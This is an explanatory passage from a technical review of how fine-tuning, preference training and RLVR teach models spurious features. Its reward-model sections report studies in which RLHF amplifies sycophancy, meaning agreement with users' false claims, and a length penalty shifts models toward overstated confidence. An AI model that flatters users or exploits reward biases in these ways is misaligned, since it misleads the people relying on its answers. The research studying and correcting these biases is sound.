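Chen and colleagues explain the results through the singular values of the features. They arrange the features of many images in a matrix and split it into independent patterns. Each singular value σᵢ measures the strength of one pattern, and pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ is its share of the total. They calculate two quantities:

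- Singular value entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is higher when the strength is spread over more patterns.
- The largest singular value ratio, −log p₁, is higher when the strongest pattern has a *smaller* share, despite its name.

If four patterns have strengths 6, 2, 1 and 1, the entropy is 1.09 and the ratio is 0.51. If the strengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1, these rise to 1.28 and 0.92. Pretraining noise changed the features in this direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that a little noise makes the network use more patterns, so a new last layer has more of them to use, but that further noise fills the extra patterns with memorised errors. Meanwhile, the share of the strongest pattern, which they associate with transfer to new domains, keeps falling.

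The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues added a small network on top of the frozen features and trained it with two extra goals, to spread out the patterns and to strengthen the largest. The clean pretrained network then did best on ID tasks, and the OOD gap between clean and slightly noisy pretraining narrowed. But much of the improvement in accuracy can come from the added network alone. For one model pretrained on two billion captioned images, OOD accuracy rose from 66.9% to 69.5% with the added network alone, and to 70.5% with the extra goals included.

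Changing more of the pretrained parameters reduced both the benefit and the harm of noise. The differences were largest when only a new last layer was trained, smaller with LoRA and smallest with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning left little difference for ResNet-50 but a significant one for ViT-B/16. Chen and colleagues used at most 27 million captioned images and did not pretrain a language model on noisy text. They point out that CLIP trained on two billion largely uncleaned pairs only matches CLIP trained on 400 million carefully cleaned ones. This suggests that noise still matters at a larger scale, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

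## What supervised fine-tuning adds or damages

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model worse outside its fine-tuning data even when every label is right. It can damage pretrained features that would have worked in new domains, and it can teach the model a spurious feature that occurs only in the fine-tuning data. Both harms are easy to miss because in-distribution accuracy usually rises.

### How fine-tuning damages good features

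In a two-layer network, the pretrained weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged can do harm, because every input passes through the same output layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a linear network with output f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns an input x into k features and the vector v, the output layer, combines them into a prediction.

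For one example with target y, let r = y − vᵀBx be the error. With a squared-error loss, an update with learning rate η changes B by 2ηr·vxᵀ and v by 2ηr·Bx. If a direction u is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input, then xᵀu = 0 and the change in Bu is 2ηr·v(xᵀu) = 0, so u keeps its pretrained features. The output layer, however, has adapted to the new features of the fine-tuning inputs, so it no longer fits the old features that OOD inputs still produce. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

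Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the output layer only has to double it. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. If developers train only the output weight v, starting from 0, it rises to 2 and the model is correct for every input. If they train both layers, v and b₁ grow together until v·b₁ = 2. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. Since b₂ is still 1, the model's answer for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 is 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early would make this error larger, because v rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 during training.

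The general theorem gives a lower bound on the OOD error at every moment of fine-tuning:

√L_OOD ≥ √σ · [(cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖)/(1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε]

L_OOD is the mean squared error on OOD inputs, and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix, E[xxᵀ]. The vector w\* holds the correct input weights, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. θ is the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and those missing from the fine-tuning data. φ measures how far the starting output layer v₀ is from the ideal one v\*, with φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|.

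The bound is therefore highest when the pretrained features are good and the output layer starts far from the ideal, as a random one usually does. This suggests training the output layer first and then the whole network, which is called LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning). In the example, v would start the second step at 2, so the error would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT works when the pretrained features are perfect, but have no such guarantee for imperfect ones.

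They then fine-tuned image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets. For example, one network was fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of objects.

| Layers trained | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer alone | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

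Three of the ten tests, with gaps of 18 to 24 points each, account for most of the 6.9-point average OOD gap between the first two rows. Training all layers did better than training the output layer alone on the two tests most like the fine-tuning data. With a weaker pretrained network, it also did better on photographs of animals (71% against 66% OOD). Both exceptions fit the theory, which requires good pretrained features and a large change of domain. Early stopping did not close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the checkpoint and learning rate, training all layers averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the output layer alone.

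Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved more, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small, so the OOD photographs evidently share many directions with the ID ones. Training the output layer first reduced both distances to about a twentieth of these values.

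### How the finding has held up

Later work confirms that fine-tuning can lower OOD accuracy but casts doubt on the explanation and the remedy, especially for CLIP. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, so the descriptions provide a ready-made output layer. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on photographs and tested it on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches.

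| Training of CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Photographs (ID) | Other styles (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| All layers, starting from the text-based output layer | 88.5% | 54.7% |
| All layers, output layer starting at zero | 87.7% | 53.0% |
| Output layer alone | 86.0% | 47.5% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 86.7% | 46.0% |

Training the output layer first gave the worst OOD accuracy, although it reduced the changes to the features. The methods ranked in the same order on the ImageNet tests. Fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images more than those of photographs, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

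Training only the output layer leaves the features unchanged, but it lowered OOD accuracy by 10.8 points compared with the untuned model. That loss must come from the new output layer, which learned weights that suit photographs. For a model that already has a good output layer, replacing it may do more harm than changing the features.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy after fine-tuning also depends on the training settings. Kumar and colleagues and Nam and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP network on ImageNet, then tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. Kumar and colleagues measured 52.4% accuracy, while Nam and colleagues measured 64.2% with an output layer that started at zero. Nam and colleagues also found that higher learning rates and longer training lowered OOD accuracy, so such settings may have caused some of the damage in the earlier experiments. In *The Geometry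 of Robustness* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of a smaller CLIP network on ImageNet raised in-distribution accuracy from 63.4% to 74.9% and lowered average OOD accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.6%. However, *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the OOD loss as severe.

Training the output layer before fine-tuning the whole model has worked better outside CLIP. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that this method made language models more accurate on out-of-distribution data than ordinary fine-tuning did, and usually changed their features less. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found it consistently better than other methods for adapting a shared model to each participant's data. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning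 in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole vision model on little data often lowers its performance, even when the output layer is trained first.

The record may be mixed partly because some tasks need features the pretrained model lacks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has all but one of the features it needs. An output layer trained alone compensates for the missing feature by giving the others the wrong weights. Once the rest of the network starts to learn the missing feature, these weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features, training the output layer first delayed the damage, but the damage still ended up about as large as with ordinary fine-tuning.

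In the same simulation, giving the output layer a much higher learning rate than the hidden layer also largely prevented it, as did penalising changes to the hidden weights from their pretrained values. But when Kumar and colleagues tested both approaches on the animal photographs, training the output layer first did better than either.

A simpler way to protect pretrained features is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), this helped when untuned CLIP was already good at the task. On photographs from wildlife cameras, where untuned CLIP does poorly, the fine-tuned models did better without averaging.

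### A sentence pattern as a spurious feature

Fine-tuning data can also contain spurious features, separate from any bias inherited from pretraining. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would learn to associate a subject area with a sentence pattern. They treated each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, as a subject area, and gave each its own pattern of parts of speech. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, predecessors of Olmo 3, to supply the second item in pairs such as Catalonia and Spain, using 21,606 examples.

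Researchers tested five variants of each prompt, first with the subject area's own pattern and then with one from another area, such as asking for a place's country with the pattern used for genres. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with the wording for countries as an example.

| Variant | Example | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
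| Synonyms, same pattern | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms, same pattern | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same pattern | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

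With the exact training wording, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the pattern came from another area. Smaller models showed similar drops, from 0.93 to 0.42 with 1 billion parameters and from 0.92 to 0.51 with 7 billion. The drop was also similar without earlier instruction tuning, from 0.94 to 0.37 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

The errors often matched the borrowed pattern. When Shaib and colleagues asked about Catalonia using the pattern for facts about what kind of thing something is, one model answered "province" instead of "Spain". "Province" is a sensible answer to that prompt, because the pattern was the main clue to which fact they wanted. They had written all the sentences as neutral statements of association so that no word would reveal the subject area. The experiment shows that fine-tuning easily teaches a model to use this clue, but not that the model would follow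 the pattern when the words clearly ask for something else.

The antonym test doesn't settle that question, although Shaib and colleagues take its high scores as a sign that the pattern can override meaning. In the example, something that lacks detachment from Spain is still connected to Spain, so the two reversals largely cancel out. In the random-word test, by contrast, accuracy was only 0.13 even though the prompts kept the same parts of speech, so the pattern alone is not enough to produce the right answer. The models probably also used familiar function words or the general form of a fluent sentence.

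### The same test on released models

Shaib and colleagues next tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data built from fixed templates. They did not know which templates each model had seen with which questions, so they sorted the prompts by whether the model answered them correctly. If a model answered a question correctly with templates 1, 2 and 4 but wrongly with 3 and 5, then 1, 2 and 4 counted as in-domain and 3 and 5 as cross-domain. They then tested synonyms, antonyms, random words and paraphrases in each group.

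On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, replacing words with synonyms gave these results:

| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sorting prompts this way makes a gap likely whatever the cause. A prompt with a few synonyms swapped in resembles the original, so it will tend to succeed or fail as the original did. Any model with a stable sensitivity to wording would show a gap, even if its training data contained no link between patterns and subject areas.

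Similar in-domain and cross-domain scores don't show that a model has learned the task properly, either. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.84 in-domain and 0.81 cross-domain with synonyms. Shaib and colleagues think it scored similarly across all the variants because it had memorised the questions and answers.

The samples also seem small, since Llama's four in-domain scores on the sentiment task (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50) are all multiples of one sixth. Of the models tested, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data, and none is a reasoning model. The controlled fine-tuning experiment is therefore much better evidence than the results for released models, which are also old by current standards.

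### Answering questions about videos without the video

A model with two kinds of input can learn to rely on the wrong one. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned video language models on multiple-choice questions about short clips. The options described similar actions, such as pushing an object from left to right or from right to left. To make the video necessary, they first removed every question that the untuned model answered correctly from the text alone in three attempts.

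The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new questions of the same kind and on Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written options.

| | Before, with video | After, with video | Before, text alone | After, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of questions | 49.1% | 89.6% | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | 61.1% | 61.1% | 21.3% | 38.3% |

On Perception Test, the model's accuracy from the text alone rose by 17 points, while its accuracy with the video did not change. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model had come to rely less on the video and more on a textual shortcut. On the original kind of question, a large rise in accuracy with the video hid the same shortcut.

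The filter somewhat exaggerates the 17-point rise. It leaves the untuned model below chance by construction, so part of the rise could be a return towards chance. The evidence is clearer on the original questions, where the fine-tuned model scores 49.8% from text alone, almost twice the chance level of 25.7%. All seven models in the study gained at least 20 points in text-only accuracy on these questions. The shortcut appeared in the first epoch and with as few as 1,000 training questions, so neither early stopping nor a smaller dataset would have prevented it.

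Shuffling the options left the shortcut almost unchanged, and Shin and colleagues do not identify the pattern behind it. The way they built the questions offers a partial explanation. In eight of the 16 groups of actions, two of the four options were never correct. A model that learns to rule out those two can get half of these questions right without the video by guessing between the other two.

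Their remedy restricts the LoRA updates instead of the data. They ran the untuned model on 400 questions without the video and found the directions that contained 95% of the strength of each layer's inputs, about 7% of all directions. They then replaced each update ΔW with ΔW(I − UUᵀ), where the columns of U are these directions, so that the update doesn't change the layer's response to them. The researchers chose which directions to protect, whereas in the linear network that Kumar and colleagues studied, directions stayed unchanged because they were missing from the data.

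With this restriction, accuracy with the video on the original questions was 89.2%, while the gain from text alone shrank from 30.5 points to 6.0. On Perception Test, accuracy with the video rose to 64.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy with the video on four of the six new benchmarks tested, but the restricted version did better on all six, so the shortcut seems to have reduced the benefit of fine-tuning.

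### Fine-tuning on counterexamples

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's reliance on spurious features if the data contain enough counterexamples. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether this carries over to spurious features absent from the fine-tuning data. They began with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected the errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature, such as mistaking a sunny scene for a rainy one because it contains an umbrella.

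To check each case, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the case if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the images with the feature. The benchmark, SpuriVerse, covers 124 spurious correlations, each with one original image and ten generated ones.

They then fine-tuned two models on some of the correlations and tested them on original images from other correlations. The table also shows accuracy on ordinary questions from the same sources.

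| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen correlations | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original counterexamples | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated counterexamples | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
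| Generated counterexamples and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Fine-tuning on the generated counterexamples roughly doubled accuracy on unseen correlations but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions instead lowered that accuracy by only about 2 points, so most of the loss came from the counterexamples. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of the loss but reduced the improvement on unseen correlations.

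Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that they had previously used shortcuts to answer many ordinary questions. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In every counterexample, the most tempting answer is wrong, so a model can do well by avoiding whatever the most prominent object suggests. This rule would also work for unseen counterexamples but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The results fit both explanations. They also come from tests with about 25 original images in each of five splits, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

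## How preference training rewards the wrong features

Preference data record which of two responses an annotator preferred, but not why. If the preferred responses tend to be longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable, a model can lower its loss by favouring those features. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong.

Even a weak correlation in preference data can teach a model the wrong feature. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the difference varied between datasets, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

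### DPO as logistic regression

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO) in a simplified model. A list of numbers φ describes the features of each response, such as its accuracy and length, and the model's probability for a response is proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ holds one weight per feature. For each pair, Δφ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. If θ is measured from the weights the model had before DPO, the loss for a pair is

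−log σ(β θ·Δφ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Preference training here is logistic regression on the feature difference Δφ between the two responses in each pair, with β θ·Δφ as the margin. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Each pair changes the weights θ in proportion to β(1 − σ(β θ·Δφ))Δφ, where σ is the logistic function.

Near the start of training the margins are small, and 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4. The average update is then (β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ. Here μ is the mean of Δφ, and Σ is its second moment, the mean of ΔφΔφᵀ, which records how much each feature differs within pairs and how the differences go together. The weights settle where the update is zero:

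Σθ = (2/β)μ

An ordinary linear reward model obeys the same equation with β = 1 and starting weights of zero.

### Two routes to a spurious weight

Suppose there is one core feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length. Both variances are 1, their correlation is 0.5 and β = 1. Preferred responses score higher by 0.05 on accuracy and 0.04 on length, on average. The equation becomes

θ_c + 0.5θ_s = 0.10
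0.5θ_c + θ_s = 0.08

The solution is θ_c = 0.08 for accuracy and θ_s = 0.04 for length, so the model prefers the longer of two equally accurate responses.

With correlation ρ and both variances equal to 1, the spurious weight is (2/β)(μ_s − ρμ_c)/(1 − ρ²). It can differ from zero for two reasons:

- The feature is more common in preferred responses. With μ_s = 0.04 and no correlation, the weight on length is 0.08.
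- The feature correlates with a core feature. With a correlation of 0.5 but no average difference in length, the weight is −0.067. Longer responses are usually more accurate here, so if they still win no more often than short ones, the best fit counts length against them.

The two effects can also cancel. In the example, they cancel at μ_s = 0.025, the difference in length that the correlation with accuracy would produce by itself. If annotators' choices followed the logistic formula using accuracy alone, DPO with unlimited data would give length no weight. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, which allows this exception. The spurious weight therefore remains with unlimited data only if length helps predict preferences beyond what the model's core features predict. This could happen because length influences annotators, or because the model represents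 accuracy poorly.

Even in the exceptional case, the first update is proportional to μ, so the model starts by giving length some weight and has to unlearn it. Simplicity bias could slow this unlearning in a real network.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More pairs from the same source give better estimates of μ and Σ but don't change their true values, so training converges more precisely on the same spurious weight. The weight does no harm until the correlation changes. In the example, the average margin is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0056. If preferred responses in a new setting are 0.04 shorter instead of 0.04 longer, the margin falls to 0.0024, a drop of 57%.

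Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small neural network. When the spurious correlations were reversed, its accuracy stayed near 25%, worse than guessing, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. One spurious feature tracked quality with much less noise than the core features, so it remained the better predictor. This fits the experiments with coloured digits, where more data led networks to rely on the core feature only if it was the best predictor.

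### Training on ties

The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and to pick the "preferred" response at random. The two responses in a tie have the same core features, and the random labels make their spurious difference zero on average. Ties therefore add only to the spurious variance term in Σ.

Suppose the ties raise that term from 1 to 4 in the example, as they would if they made up 30% of the training set and their own variance term were 7. The second equation becomes 0.5θ_c + 4θ_s = 0.08, and the weights change to 0.096 for accuracy and 0.008 for length. Reversing the difference in length now lowers the average margin by 12.5% instead of 57%.

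Random labels on ties help here because the logistic loss rises more when a label contradicts a strong preference than it falls when a label matches one. The model's average loss on a tie is therefore lowest when it scores both responses equally instead of strongly preferring the longer one.

The linear analysis assumes fixed features and small margins. Training a deep network can change the features, and large margins make the approximation to σ inaccurate. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on choosing the better of two hotels. Quality depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. In the training data, spurious details such as the building's age and the lobby's size had a correlation of 0.99 with quality. The table shows accuracy after DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, both without ties and with ties making up 30% of the data.

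| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ at random in spurious details | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With ties whose spurious details follow quality | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The last row shows that extra data alone doesn't explain the full gain when the correlation is reversed. Under the linear account, a model that still relies on the spurious details should do worse when the correlation is reversed than when it is removed, and the second row doesn't entirely fit this. In a separate test that varied the proportion of ties, 10% ties gave about half the improvement that 50% did.

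Someone still has to find equally good responses, which is easy with invented hotels but much harder with ordinary answers. A judge swayed by length may wrongly call two ordinary answers equal.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties to use when only some can be included. Training on a tie changes the weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin by which the trained model prefers one response over the other. If the model is indifferent, the tie doesn't change the weights. For the same difference in features, the change is about eight times as large at m = 2 as at m = 0.2. The direction of the change also matters, and some ties increase reliance on spurious features because the other weights readjust.

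Calculating a tie's full effect requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Choosing the ties with the largest margins needs less computation. Moya and colleagues prove that, if the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution, this is the best rule on average among those that use only margins. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, it gave 92.1% accuracy on a version of the hotel task, against 74.6% for randomly chosen ties. In a second task, the safer of two responses was always preferred. The safer response usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in testing. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Both tasks used spurious features that the researchers had added and knew how to change, so the results don't show how well the method works on natural preference data.

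### Biases in reward models

A reward model's bias can grow when developers train a language model against it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the ideal result of such training, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(br) and rescales, where r is the reward and b is the strength of optimisation. Suppose 30% of a model's responses endorse a user's false claim, and their reward is 1 point higher than that of the rest. Training with b = 1 raises their share to 54%, and b = 2 raises it to 76%. If the model almost never endorses the claim before training, the share changes little.

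Under weak optimisation, a model agrees with users more often if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose half of the responses agree with the user, and a tenth of these get a reward of 4 while the rest get 0. Every response that corrects the user gets 1. The average reward is then 0.4 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. Weak optimisation (b = 0.1) slightly lowers the share of agreeing responses, to 49%, but strong optimisation (b = 1) raises it to 70%. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration.

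Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured such biases in five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a standard leaderboard. To test for length bias, they took school mathematics questions and compared wrong answers with right answers of about 170 or 480 words. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the long answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

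All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included doubt. Adding doubt to the right answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model judged correctly and added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
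|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

They then tried to remove each bias by editing the models' activations. For length, they took the average difference between a model's activations for long and short correct answers, and removed that direction from its final layer. This method reduced the biases for length, expressions of doubt and the position of an answer in a list, with little effect on general accuracy. It did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. Users are often right, so agreement is hard to separate from correctness.

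A preference for formatting is less clearly a mistake, because structure can make an answer easier to use. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes the number of paragraphs, along with length, among the style features that can bias reward models. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models' preference for structured answers was fairly close to people's own, with a miscalibration of about 15%, compared with over 50% for vague answers and for jargon.

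*BiasReducer* (2026) isolates cases where style and preference conflict. Its test set contains pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. These pairs act as the minority group for length and formatting.

### When one bias replaces another

Reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature can increase its reliance on another. The linear equation shows this when its two features are length and a confident tone, both spurious. With a mean difference of 0.04 for each feature and the same correlation of 0.5 as before, both weights are 0.053. Adding ties that differ only in length, enough to raise its variance term to 4, lowers the weight on length to 0.011 but raises the weight on confidence to 0.075. The same shift helped in the earlier example because the other feature was accuracy. To reduce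 both weights here, the ties would have to vary both spurious features.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model, with a penalty for every token in the response.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
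| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the damage to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, which reward models tend to favour. Part of the effect may be more direct, since deleting "I'm not sure" shortens an answer.

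Standard tests of a reward model can miss a failed attempt to correct a bias because they score a fixed set of responses, while the language model produces different ones as it trains. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on such a test, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. In their proof, the three cases differ only in the starting language model.

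An existing correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative for all four recent reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. The correlation within a prompt matters more because training a language model involves choosing among responses to the same prompt.

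Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model, or to pick the best of several responses, and then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve showed that quality improved after optimisation but did not measure the other biases.

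An alternative is to correct several biases together. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) does this for features such as verbosity and agreeable tone. It reports higher accuracy on new kinds of data, and less reliance on shortcuts in the language models trained afterwards. Such tests can still miss a model's shift to relying on a feature that nobody measured.

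### SFT, DPO and KTO with the same planted features

SFT uses only the preferred responses, so it might seem less likely than DPO to learn what separates them from the rejected ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from individual responses marked good or bad. They planted a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the training data and tested three Llama models (3 to 70 billion parameters) on ordinary questions. The table shows average accuracy at 10% and 90%.

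| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right answers contain a common word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Mathematics: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions about a passage: right answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions about a passage: the answer comes late in the passage | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
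| Questions about a passage: the preferred response is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are better for mathematics and that SFT is better for questions about a passage, but the planted patterns explain little of the difference between methods. In mathematics, SFT scored far below DPO even when only 10% of examples contained the pattern, and its accuracy rose when the pattern became more common. The clearest harm came from the "no answer" pattern, which SFT evidently learned to imitate.

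DPO's results changed least when the share of planted data rose from 10% to 90%, possibly because DPO changed the models least overall. SFT ran for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO ran for one pass at 0.000003. With 10% planted data, DPO scored between 30% and 31% on passages whichever pattern the data contained, as would be expected if training had little effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DPO would resist these patterns if it trained the models as intensively as SFT did.

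## Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys and in new domains

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own answers, so a wrong answer key misleads it only if it sometimes gives the same wrong answer. In SFT, by contrast, every wrong demonstration adds to the loss.

### From the answer key to the update

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but the answer key contains 15. The model writes eight answers, and each one that matches the key earns a reward of 1. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all eight.

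| The model's answers | Advantage with the right key (12) | Advantage with the wrong key (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers of 12 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Two answers of 15 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| One answer of 9 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The update adds (η/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x) to the parameters, where η is the learning rate, G is the number of answers, Aᵢ is the advantage of answer yᵢ, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer to question x. With the wrong key, the update makes the answer 15 more likely and the answer 12 less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives rare matches more weight, so a single match among 16 answers gets an advantage of about 3.9.

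If none of the eight answers had been 15, every reward and every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a key inactive, and a wrong key active if the model can produce its answer. Inactive keys still do harm by wasting questions. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 800 mathematics questions, its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 44.5% with 10% inactive keys and 36.1% with 50%.

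### When random checking errors only slow learning

The simplest case is a checker that makes mistakes at random. Let TPR be the probability that a right answer passes and FPR the probability that a wrong one does. If a share a of the model's answers is right, the expected reward is

a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR = FPR + J·a, where J = TPR − FPR.

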